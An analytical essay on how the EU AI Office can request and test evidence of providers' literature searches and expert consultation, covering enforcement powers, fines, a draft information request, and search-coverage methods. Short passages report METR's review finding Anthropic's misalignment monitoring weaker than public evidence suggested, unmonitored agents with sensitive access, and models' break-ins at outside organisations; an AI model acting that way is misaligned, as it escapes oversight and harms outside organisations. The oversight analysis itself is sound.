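*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the third draft of the code with safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies. It collects passages relevant to each measure, and for most measures these come from at least five companies. It does not assess whether any company complied.

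The exercise showed that several companies already voluntarily described much of what the draft asked for, which was useful when companies were arguing over whether the draft asked for anything new. It is less useful for checking a search, because a sentence such as "we consult domain experts" qualifies as a relevant passage under this method however long the consultation took.

In an October 2026 GovAI report on biological risk, experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity identified two gaps besides the problem of comparing evaluations. Providers give inconsistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which offer selected users different access from the standard public release. Outsiders can also see little of how providers monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk before and after release. The second gap matters for outside evidence because such findings could come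 from new laboratory studies.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritises five, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks. None of the five concerns literature reviews or expert consultation. Even specialists who want better reporting seem to have focused on tests and safeguards, perhaps because those are easier to standardise. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. SecureBio (2026) lists GovAI as a member of a consortium that won a contract to help the Office with biological and other weapons risks, so GovAI has some connection to the Office.

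METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most informative of these readings, because METR saw material the public did not. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

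The withheld examples concerned monitoring inside the company, so they are not direct evidence of how it used literature or experts. But they show that a careful reader of a long and fairly candid public report can still form too favourable a picture. The same could happen with outside evidence if a company redacted the studies or interviews that worried it most.

METR's other reviews show that the gap varies in size. For a March review of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) received five passages that were missing from the public text. It put the public and non-public evidence it had used in separate lists, and counted external research as public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February risk report. It had found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

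METR returned to that subject in November with much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR still included a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss.

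A provider could do the same for a literature search or a set of interviews. It could safely inform readers by saying, for example, that it had consulted six specialists in synthetic biology, that two of them thought the risk was higher than the company did, and that their detailed answers were too dangerous to publish.

### What silence in a public document proves

When the method section is missing, the public lacks evidence of a search, but the company may still have done one. Careful companies also have reasons to leave the method out. The Code does not ask them to publish it, few readers want it, and lawyers tend to cut whatever a critic could use.

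A published search method is much stronger evidence of how well a provider searched than the absence of one, particularly when outsiders can repeat the search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all providers search well, that 15% of those publish their method, and that 5% of the rest publish something that looks like one. The chance that a provider searched well then rises from 50% to 75% if it publishes a method, but falls only to about 47% if it doesn't.

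If publication became normal and 80% of the careful providers published their methods, the chance that a silent provider had searched well would drop to about 17%. Each provider that publishes a proper account therefore gives a little more reason to doubt those that don't. Silence would be weaker evidence of a poor search for biological weapons, because a published list of search terms and useful papers could help an attacker. That reason for silence doesn't apply to searches for research on political persuasion.

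In an earlier risk report, Anthropic redacted a whole appendix, including its title, but left the entry in the table of contents. Outsiders therefore know that something is missing and can ask about it, which they can't do when a company never mentions a study. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought well of the August report on the condition that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. The report does contain embarrassing admissions, such as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Such admissions make a company more believable, but no number of them can establish that it has disclosed everything.

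External audits could reduce the doubt. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an external audit of the risk reports but has not done so.

The AI Office can see more than the public because it receives Model Reports almost entirely without redactions. If a Model Report also contains nothing about outside evidence, that is more troubling than the same gap in a public summary, though the provider may still hold the records internally. The Office can also check Model Reports against providers' public documents. For example, OpenAI has said publicly that its risk assessments draw on literature reviews and market analyses. If its Model Report rates a risk without mentioning either, the Office can ask which review informed the rating and who wrote it.

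## What can the AI Office demand, and what follows if the answer is thin or false?

The AI Office will usually ask such questions informally at first. It already holds "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls a "first tool of choice". The Office keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue can't settle. Dialogue suits questions about a literature search, which the person who did the reading could answer best. But a company does not have to send that person, and the Act sets no fine for declining to talk.

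The formal powers have been in force since 2 August 2026. They legally belong to the Commission, which acts through the Office. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have another year to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. But if a provider reuses an old model's literature review for a newer model, the review is part of the newer model's risk assessment, and the Office can ask about it now.

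### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 91*). Search records probably count as additional information, because Articles 53 and 55 don't mention them. Since the information must be "necessary", the Office could justify asking for the emails in which staff discussed an alarming study, but would struggle to justify asking for every email the study's author sent that year.

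The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can also send a request when its scientific panel has given good reasons for it or, according to the European Commission, when a national authority needs the information for its own supervision. The provider must answer. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company stays fully responsible for what they write.

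The Act sets no minimum time for an answer. A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes. An earlier case under the Digital Services Act suggests that deadlines can be short. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) describes a request about the risks of AI features in Bing. The Commission first asked on 14 March 2024, then announced a legally binding request on 17 May with a deadline of 27 May. A provider that had not recorded its search could hardly reconstruct it in ten days, though it could export a saved one.

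### The requests of August 2026

The first requests under the AI Act went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Other dates in the press refer to when the news came out. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates the Commission's own statement to 1 September.

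The number of recipients is less clear. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Virkkunen told Euractiv that there were two sets of requests, one to more than 30 companies about copyright and one to some developers of the most advanced models about security. Most likely, "more than 30" covers both sets, and only a few companies had to answer on security. Mätzler's account fits this, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

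The Commission did not publish a list of the companies that received requests. Virkkunen said that some advanced providers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, so not receiving a request would be little evidence of whether a company complied. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links to their models' break-ins at outside organisations.

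Virkkunen said the Commission's security questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. None of the press accounts mentions literature reviews, expert interviews or estimates of risk. The question about outside recommendations comes closest, because a company could hardly answer it well without saying who advised it and what it did with the advice. The additional Article 55 questions may have covered more than the topics Virkkunen mentioned. But the Office seems to have started with security and testing, where the summer's incidents had exposed problems, and there is no sign that it has yet examined how any provider searches for outside evidence.

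### What a Commission evaluation can find

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It may use independent experts for either purpose.

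The AI Office can demand very broad access. The procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), mention source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

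Almost none of this helps to check a literature search. A model's weights do not show which papers the safety team read before release. The listed kinds of access do not include training data, the subject of one of the Code's eight example methods, although the list is open-ended.

An evaluation can still test a conclusion that the provider drew from its search. A provider might read the research on persuasion and rate the risk of manipulation as low, and the Office's experts might then find the model unusually persuasive. That would show the rating was wrong, but the search may have been excellent if nobody had yet published a study of such a capable model. A careless search can also produce a correct rating by luck. At most, the test gives the Office a good reason to ask how the provider reached its conclusion.

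Under Article 92, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting access to its model. The dialogue can cover internal testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures and measures" for mitigating systemic risk, so the Office could use it to ask how the provider gathers outside evidence. But the dialogue is voluntary. After a thin answer to a written request, the Office can therefore end up with powerful tests of the model but only questions about the search that the provider may decline to answer.

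The extent of these powers before a model goes on sale is also disputed. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply from the start of a large training run. But the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that using the powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions", because the Act is built around placing products on the market.

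The dispute matters less for outside evidence than for testing, because the Office can ask about the literature review behind a model already on sale, even if the same review supports an unreleased successor. For a provider's first model, the Office might have to wait until after the release decision, which the search should have informed.

### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a provider comply with the rules, add safeguards or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

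Recalling a model over a poor literature review would be disproportionate unless the missing evidence revealed a serious danger. A binding commitment suits the problem better, such as a promise by the provider to repeat its search on a named risk every six months and give the Office the exported results. The provider would have to present the commitment as a way of addressing the risk, which should not be difficult when the Office's complaint is that nobody has assessed the risk properly.

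The last step is a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request, supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", ignoring a requested measure, or refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for information and access breaches, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all breaches.

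The early record under the Digital Services Act suggests that fines will come slowly. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases against large platforms within months, but that none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year.

### Why a false answer is easier to punish than a weak search

To fine a provider for a weak search, the Commission would have to show that the provider's work fell short of the general duty in Article 55. It would need to establish what a competent assessment of that risk would have covered, and that the provider's omissions made its own assessment inadequate. Proof that the provider read only 12 papers would not be enough. The provider could reply that its own tests covered what the search missed, that Measure 3.1 leaves the depth of the search to its judgement, or that the missing study looks important only in hindsight. Each side could find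 respectable experts to support it.

Detecting a false answer takes much less expertise than judging a thin one. Suppose a provider tells the Office that it searched three databases in March, but its own files show that it searched one in September. An official who knows nothing about biology or persuasion can see the contradiction. The Commission still has to prove negligence or intent, but a company that misreports its own records will find it hard to show that it took care.

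The Office needs something to compare the answer with, but the answer and the records both come from the same company. A consistent set of invented documents might survive the check, although inventing them would take several people, any of whom could later confess. Whether an answer is incomplete also depends on the question. If the Office asks only whether the provider reviewed the literature, "yes" is a complete answer.

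It is also unclear whether this fine covers false statements in a Model Report, which the provider submits without an Article 91 request. Article 101's wording on misleading information could cover anything a provider supplies, but Article 91 mentions the fines only in connection with requests. The Office can avoid this question by quoting the statement in a request and asking the provider to confirm it, because the reply then falls within Article 91.

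#### What this does to the way providers write

A lawyer reviewing a Model Report has good reason to prefer "we reviewed the relevant literature" to "we searched two databases from 2 to 6 March", because the vague statement is hard to disprove and a single wrong date would make the precise one incorrect. That advantage disappears when the Office asks specific questions, because a vague reply is then incomplete. Providers that expect such questions therefore have a reason to save their search terms and results when they search. WSGR Data Advisor already advises companies to set up legal review and accuracy checks for replies to the Office.

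A provider can also protect itself by admitting that its search was poor. If it truthfully answers, "One member of staff spent an afternoon on this and kept no list", that answer is correct and complete. The AI Office can then accuse the provider only of a weak search, which is harder to prove than a false or incomplete answer.

In an invented example, a provider with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million for either a weak search or a false answer. Suppose that the Commission would in practice impose a tenth of that, €6 million, and that a proper search costs €200,000. If the chance of a fine for a weak search is 2%, the expected fine is €120,000, which is less than the cost of the search. If the chance of a fine for a false answer is 30%, the expected fine for lying about the search is €1.8 million. A company that cared only about fines would therefore skip the search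 and admit it.

Real companies also care about their reputation, their relations with the Office and the danger itself, so few are likely to behave quite like this. But the Office shouldn't expect its power to punish false answers to improve searches directly. That power mainly makes the answers reliable, and it is then up to the Office to act when an answer reveals a weak search. A truthful admission also makes the case about the weak search easier, because it settles what the provider did and leaves only the question of whether that was enough.

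Careful companies may worry about being penalised for honest mistakes. For example, someone reconstructing a search from memory may say that the team read 40 papers when it read 34. The Office can reduce this worry by inviting providers to mark figures as estimates. Article 101 also requires any fine to reflect the gravity of the infringement.

### No inspections and no compulsory interviews

The Commission's powers over model providers do not allow it to enter their offices, search their computers or question their staff. Articles 91 and 92 cover information and access to the model, and the implementing regulation adds procedure but no power of inspection. A news report on the August requests, *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, calls them "inspections" in its headline, but they were requests for information.

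The Commission does have such powers under other laws. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, in a case about the online marketplace Temu under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission also alleges that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents, so an inspection can be a useful check on written answers.

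EU product-safety law also allows on-site inspections, and the Office supervises some AI systems that companies build on their own models. Together, these powers might one day let the Office inspect a company that runs a chatbot. They would be an awkward way to get records of the company's search for outside evidence of risk, though, because the duty to assess systemic risks belongs to the provider of the underlying model.

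The Office therefore depends on files that the company has chosen, and each request shows the company which subject interests the Office. The Office cannot secure a researcher's notes before anyone can tidy them, or ask the researcher an unexpected follow-up question. It can make up for this a little by asking for original files with their creation dates, and for a written account from the person who did the search. It can also approach people outside the company, such as former employees or experts the provider says it consulted, but Article 91 obliges only providers to answer.

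### How a case would proceed

The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first requests. It lets the Commission request information, evaluate models and request measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, so a request does not mean that a case is under way. The Commission can open proceedings later, and if it finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close them by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if that decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as a false account of a search.

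In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. A thin search alone would almost never meet that test, but it might if the search had missed published evidence of a specific danger and the provider was about to release the model.

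Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written comments of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The 21-day minimum does not apply to answers to information requests. Once it has the findings, the provider can ask for access to the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. If the Office relied on an expert's list of missing studies, the provider would therefore see the list and could answer it paper by paper. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal documents.

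The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. If a provider gives a false answer on 1 December 2026, the Commission has until 1 December 2031 to fine it. A further request on 1 June 2030 would extend the deadline to 1 June 2035, and later requests could extend it to 1 December 2036 at most. Because the Code probably sets no retention period for search records, a provider could lawfully have discarded the evidence long before the deadline.

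Uuk (2026) criticised the draft rules in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He objected that the Commission could order interim measures only before proceedings opened, and that neither the draft nor the Act explained when it could impose periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies. He also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and let independent researchers submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation contains none of these changes. The lack of periodic penalty payments matters most for search records, because a company that is slow to hand over its files faces one possible fine at the end of a long procedure, rather than a penalty that grows daily.

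### Signatories and companies that have not signed

The Office can send the same request to companies that have signed the Code and to those that have not. Both must answer truthfully and face the same maximum fine, but they differ in what the Office can measure their answers against.

If a signatory has no record of its search, it has broken its promise under the Code, and the Office can say so without first settling what Article 55 requires. Christoph suggests that the Office could make signing more attractive by visibly giving signatories the greater trust and lighter questioning that the Commission's guidelines offer. He says Meta has the clearest choice.

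A company that has not signed the Code has made no promise to search in any particular way. It can answer that it keeps no search log because nothing required one, and the Office then has to argue from Article 55 alone. The Office can still ask how the company knows its risk estimate is sound without outside evidence. Non-signatories also face extra questions, which partly make up for the missing promise.

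Under Article 101, the Commission must also take into account commitments made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. The article does not specify whether this lowers the fine for a company that signed or raises it for one that signed and then broke its commitments. If the Office trusts signatories enough to send them fewer questions, it will also get fewer precise answers from the companies that built most of the leading models. It could send few requests and still ask each signatory about one claim in detail.

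### A draft request about one claim

Suppose a provider writes in its Model Report: "We reviewed the scientific literature and found no evidence that conversations with chatbots change voting intentions more than ordinary campaign material does." The provider relies on this claim to rate the risk of harmful manipulation as low. The Office could send the following request.

- Legal basis: Article 91(1) of the AI Act.
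- Purpose: to assess whether the provider met its duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risks, as regards harmful manipulation of voters.
- Information required:
  1. Confirm whether the quoted sentence was accurate on the date of the Model Report. If it was not, correct it.
  2. List every search behind the sentence, with the sources, exact search terms and dates. Attach any saved results in their original format.
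  3. List the documents that staff read in full. For each one they set aside, give the reason they recorded at the time. If they recorded no reason, say so and do not supply one now.
  4. List any study that reported a larger effect from chatbots and that a member of the manipulation risk team knew of before release, whether or not the search found it.
  5. Provide the notes, messages or drafts that show how the result of the review entered the risk rating.
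  6. For any item above that does not exist, state whether the provider never created it or deleted it, and when.
- Deadline: 15 working days. The provider may mark any figure as an estimate.
- Fines: under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first item brings the sentence from the Model Report within Article 91. The third stops the provider from writing tidy reasons after the request arrives, which would look more careful than the original search. The sixth requires the provider to make a statement about any missing file, and that statement could itself be false, so the provider can't leave a gap and hope nobody asks about it.

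The provider would probably resist the fourth item most. It covers studies that staff knew about and did not mention, so it is the best protection against selective reporting, but people forget what they have read. Limiting the request to one team and one question keeps it answerable. The provider might also object that the fifth item exposes candid internal discussion. The Office could accept extracts if the provider explains what it removed, but the Office would then be relying on the provider to choose them.

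If the provider sends saved results from March with 410 papers and dated reasons for rejecting most of them, the Office knows that a search took place. If the provider admits that one employee typed a question into a search engine, the answer is truthful, but a sentence in the Model Report looks misleading and the Office has reason to ask why the rating should stand. If the provider sends a spreadsheet created two days after the request, the Office should ask what records it replaced.

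Even the best of these replies would leave open whether 410 papers was most of the relevant research or a small part of it.

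## How can a reviewer test whether a literature search was thorough?

A reviewer can't tell whether a search that found 410 papers was thorough without knowing roughly how many relevant papers exist, and nobody keeps a complete list. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because doctors rely on reviews that are supposed to cover every trial of a treatment. They have developed ways to check a search without such a list, and four of these would suit the AI Office. A reviewer can check the search record against a reporting standard, run the search again, see whether the original search found sources the reviewer already knew about, or do a separate search and compare the results.

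The list of known sources and the separate search both measure search coverage, the share of all relevant sources that the provider found. Reading the record and re-running the provider's search mainly test whether the provider did what it claims. A reviewer who plans to use all four tests should do the separate search before opening the provider's file, because it is hard to search independently after reading the provider's list.

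### Reading the record against PRISMA-S

A systematic review uses a stated method to try to find all the studies on a question. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) published *PRISMA-S*, a checklist for reporting the searches behind such reviews. They started with 405 possible items from 61 earlier sources and cut them to 16 through expert surveys, a conference and public comment.

Seven items cover where the researchers looked. The researchers name each database and the platform they used to search it, because the same database can return different results on different platforms. They also list the study registries, websites and reference lists they searched, and state whether they contacted authors or other experts. Six items cover how they searched, including the search terms "copied and pasted exactly as run", any limits on language or date, and the date of the last search. The other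 three cover whether anyone reviewed the search terms, how many records each source returned, and how the researchers removed duplicates.

The reviewer goes through the provider's record item by item and notes what is complete, partial or missing. The model search record described earlier would satisfy most of the important items once the provider added the names of its databases and platforms. PRISMA-S is especially helpful on web searches, which probably matter more for AI risk than for medicine. A team that uses a general search engine should report any steps it took to stop the engine personalising its results, and where it stopped reading. In one of the checklist's examples, researchers screened the first 20 Google results. That search was thin, but readers can object to it because the researchers reported it clearly.

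The PRISMA-S checklist is meant to "guide reporting, not conduct", so a provider could complete all 16 items for a search of one database with two keywords. An incomplete record is also weak evidence of a bad search, because even published medical research rarely meets the standard. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, examined 453 database searches from a random sample of 100 systematic reviews. Only 22 searches (4.9%) met all six PRISMA-S items that the team considered essential, and fewer than a quarter were reported with an exact date.

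Nearly all of those reviews appeared in 2021, the same year as PRISMA-S, so their authors may not have known about it. But search reporting was also poor in other samples. *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews* (Koffel and Rethlefsen, 2016) found that 13% of 272 reviews in leading paediatrics, surgery and cardiology journals gave a reproducible strategy for every database. In psychology, *A meta-review of transparency and reproducibility-related reporting practices in published meta-analyses* found that 37 of 99 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) reported everything a reader would need to repeat the search.

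AI companies have less excuse than these authors for omitting search details, since they face no journal word limit. The Office could promote a standard format for their search records, such as a one-page version of PRISMA-S. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the Office, to apply the Code coherently. The Office could propose the format there.

### Running the search again

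If the record includes the exact search terms, the reviewer can paste them into the same database on the same platform, exclude papers that the database added after the provider's search date, and compare the number of hits. If the provider saved its results, the reviewer can also compare the two lists paper by paper, which is a stricter test because two lists of the same length could have little in common.

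The comparison can also expose a false search date. Many databases record when they added each paper. If a provider says it searched in March but its saved results include a paper the database added in May, those results did not come from a March search.

Rethlefsen, Brigham and their team tried to re-run the 453 searches in their sample of 100 reviews. They could compare the number of hits for only 88, because the other searches were too poorly described, would not run, or needed guesswork by an expert. Of the 88, 47 came within 10% of the original number, and six were off by more than 1,000%. Only one of the 100 reviews was fully reproducible. The paper's main figure, that 10.4% of searches were reproducible, is the 47 as a share of all 453, so it counts as failures both the searches that could not be tested properly and those that gave different results.

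To reduce the problem of poor reporting, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, chose ten well-reported reviews out of 300. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, re-ran the searches without seeing the original results. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches, and the other's did in 21. The specialists also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches, although they worked from the same instructions. The likely causes included syntax errors, unreported search limits, and differences between platforms.

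A difference of 20% or 30% in the number of results is therefore not a sign of dishonesty. If a search recorded as returning 410 papers now returns 30, or 5,000, the reviewer should ask why, though the cause may be an innocent error such as a missing bracket. A close match shows that the record describes a working search. It doesn't show when the provider ran the search, since a company could run it late and limit the results to earlier dates. It also doesn't show that the search was good, since a narrow search is as easy to repeat as a broad one.

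Hamilton and colleagues also repeated later stages of the ten reviews and found that the main result seldom changed in a way that mattered. But they gave the replicators the articles that the original reviewers had found, so they did not test whether a wider search would have changed the conclusions.

### Checking for sources known in advance

The reviewer can list relevant sources before seeing the provider's results, then count how many the provider found. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list a benchmarking set. It recommends collecting the sources from varied places, such as older reviews, personal recommendations and citation trails, and asking experts to check the list.

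Suppose the list has ten sources and the provider's search had the same chance, c, of finding each one. The chance that it found at least nine is 10c⁹(1 − c) + c¹⁰, which is about 1% if c is 50% and about 74% if c is 90%.

| Real coverage of the search | Chance of finding nine or ten of the ten | Chance of finding six or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 83% |
| 70% | 15% | 35% |
| 80% | 38% | 12% |
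| 90% | 74% | 1% |

A score of nine or ten is therefore good evidence that a search wasn't really poor, but it doesn't separate 80% coverage from 90% very well. A pass mark of nine would be too strict, because a search with 90% coverage would fail about a quarter of the time. A score of six or lower is a fairer reason to ask further questions.

These figures hold only if the ten sources are typical of the literature. A search that misses half of a field can still find its ten most cited papers, so the reviewer should include some sources that are harder to find, such as a small study with a negative result, a report from a national agency or a paper in German. A list of ten obscure theses, though, would make even a thorough search look poor. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* warns that lists drawn from earlier reviews may make a search look better than it was, because they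 leave out any studies those reviews missed.

The provider must not know which articles the reviewer will use to test its search. In *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a team tested its search with 30 articles that it considered important and found 29. But the team had kept adjusting its search terms to pick up those articles, so the 97% probably overstates the share of other relevant articles it found.

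The marine team's breakdown is still a useful model. The Web of Science database yielded 25 of the 30 articles. Of the other five, three were not in that database and two did not match the search terms. A reviewer who sorts a provider's misses this way learns whether to ask about its choice of databases or its search terms. The reviewer should also check whether the provider found a source and then rejected it, which raises a question about judgement rather than coverage.

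Few researchers report this kind of test. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and 100 published plans for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, and found one such test in each group. The Office would probably have to run the test itself, and it already has some of the material. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories identifying risks take into account relevant information that the Office or its scientific panel has sent them or published. A provider that missed such a report would have overlooked something the Code specifically mentions. But these reports are the easiest to find, so the Office could use them to check whether the provider was paying attention and couldn't use them to estimate its coverage.

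### Estimating coverage from a separate search

A second search, done independently of the provider's, gives a better estimate. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) explains that the method was first used to estimate fish numbers. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

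In a literature search, the provider's sources are the marked fish. Suppose the provider finds n₁ relevant sources, the reviewer finds n₂, and m appear on both lists. The reviewer's sources serve as a sample of the literature, and the provider had already found m / n₂ of them. That fraction is the estimate of the share of all relevant sources that the provider found. Dividing n₁ by it gives a total of about n₁ × n₂ / m relevant sources.

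Suppose a provider searches for research on AI persuasion and finds 60 relevant sources. The reviewer's search finds 40, of which 30 are on the provider's list. The provider has then found about 30 / 40, or 75%, of the relevant sources, and the total number of relevant sources is about 60 × 40 / 30, or 80. The two searches found 70 different sources, so both missed about ten.

Forty sources are a small sample, so the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the provider's coverage runs from roughly 60% to 86%, which puts the total number of sources between about 70 and 100. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the search was decent and had gaps, but not that its coverage passed a threshold of 70% or 80%.

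If only ten sources appear on both lists, the estimated total becomes 60 × 40 / 10, or 240, and the provider's estimated coverage falls to 25%, with an interval of about 14% to 40%. The provider's report would look the same in both cases, because the provider still has 60 sources.

Webster and Kemp show that the standard formulas can underestimate the number of items both searches missed. They recommend estimating this number as (n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1) / m. This gives about 11 in the first case and 158 in the second, compared with 10 and 150 from the simple formula. The second estimate has a standard deviation of about 66 because it depends on only ten matches, so the reviewer would know that many items were missing, but not how many.

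#### How well the method has worked

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness*, applied the method to reports of clinical trials in one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, over almost eleven years. They searched Medline, a medical database, and separately searched the journal by hand. According to Webster and Kemp, one search found 150 articles, the other found 123, and 115 turned up in both. Spoor and colleagues estimated the total at 160, with a 95% interval of 158 to 164, so the two searches together had missed about two articles. The conditions were nearly ideal, because a single journal contains a fixed set of articles and anyone can read all of it.

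Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, tried the method on messier material. They chose two 2007 reviews of ways to find clusters in networks because neither cited the other. The reviews had 43 and 55 relevant references, with 20 in common, which gives an estimated total of 118, give or take 14. A much longer review from 2010 listed 112 articles from the same period. The agreement is encouraging, but the check was not fully independent, because the same person wrote the 2010 review and co-wrote one of the 2007 reviews. He may also have missed some relevant articles.

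In the same paper, Loe and Jensen compared the top results of academic search engines for 50 keywords. For vague keywords such as "rechargeable batteries", the engines' results overlapped so little that the estimated total grew without any useful limit. The reviewer therefore has to remove irrelevant papers from both lists before counting the overlap.

Providers could also use the method to decide when to stop searching. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* describes testing the overlap between four medical databases for this purpose. Two employees of an AI company could search separately and continue until the estimated number of missing sources was small, which would give the company a recorded reason for stopping.

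### When both searches miss the same things

The formula assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to find a source the provider found than one it missed. This assumption fails when the reviewer and the provider search the same databases with similar words. Both find the sources that are easy to find and miss the hard ones, so the overlap is too large, the estimated total is too small, and the provider's coverage looks better than it is. Spoor and colleagues warn about this problem in their own method.

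To see how large the error can be, suppose there are 120 relevant sources on AI persuasion. The main databases hold 80 of them, and the other 40 are blog posts, government reports and articles in smaller languages. The provider and the reviewer both search only the databases. The provider finds 60 sources, the reviewer finds 40, and 30 appear on both lists. As before, the formula gives a total of 80 and coverage of 75%, but the provider's real coverage is 60 out of 120, or 50%.

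Webster and Kemp write that the method fails most severely when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest. Research on AI risk has several such groups. Much of it appears as preprints (papers posted before journal review), on blogs and company websites, or in confidential government and company reports. No database covers all of this, and some of it changes or disappears. A high coverage score is therefore best read as an upper limit on the search's true coverage.

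Low overlap scores are more reliable than high ones, but they can also mislead. If the reviewer searches only in places the provider ignored, the overlap will be close to zero, and the provider can fairly complain that the comparison was rigged.

Both errors shrink if the reviewer's search is a fair sample of the whole literature, even if it is incomplete and the provider's search is not a fair sample. The reviewer should sample every kind of place where relevant work appears, including databases the provider did not use, and calculate coverage separately for each kind. A finding that the provider had 90% of the journal articles and 20% of the government reports would be more useful to the reviewer and the provider than a single average.

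The Office receives confidential Model Reports from many companies, so it may know of relevant evidence that no outsider could find. It couldn't fairly mark a provider down for missing evidence that appears only in a competitor's report.

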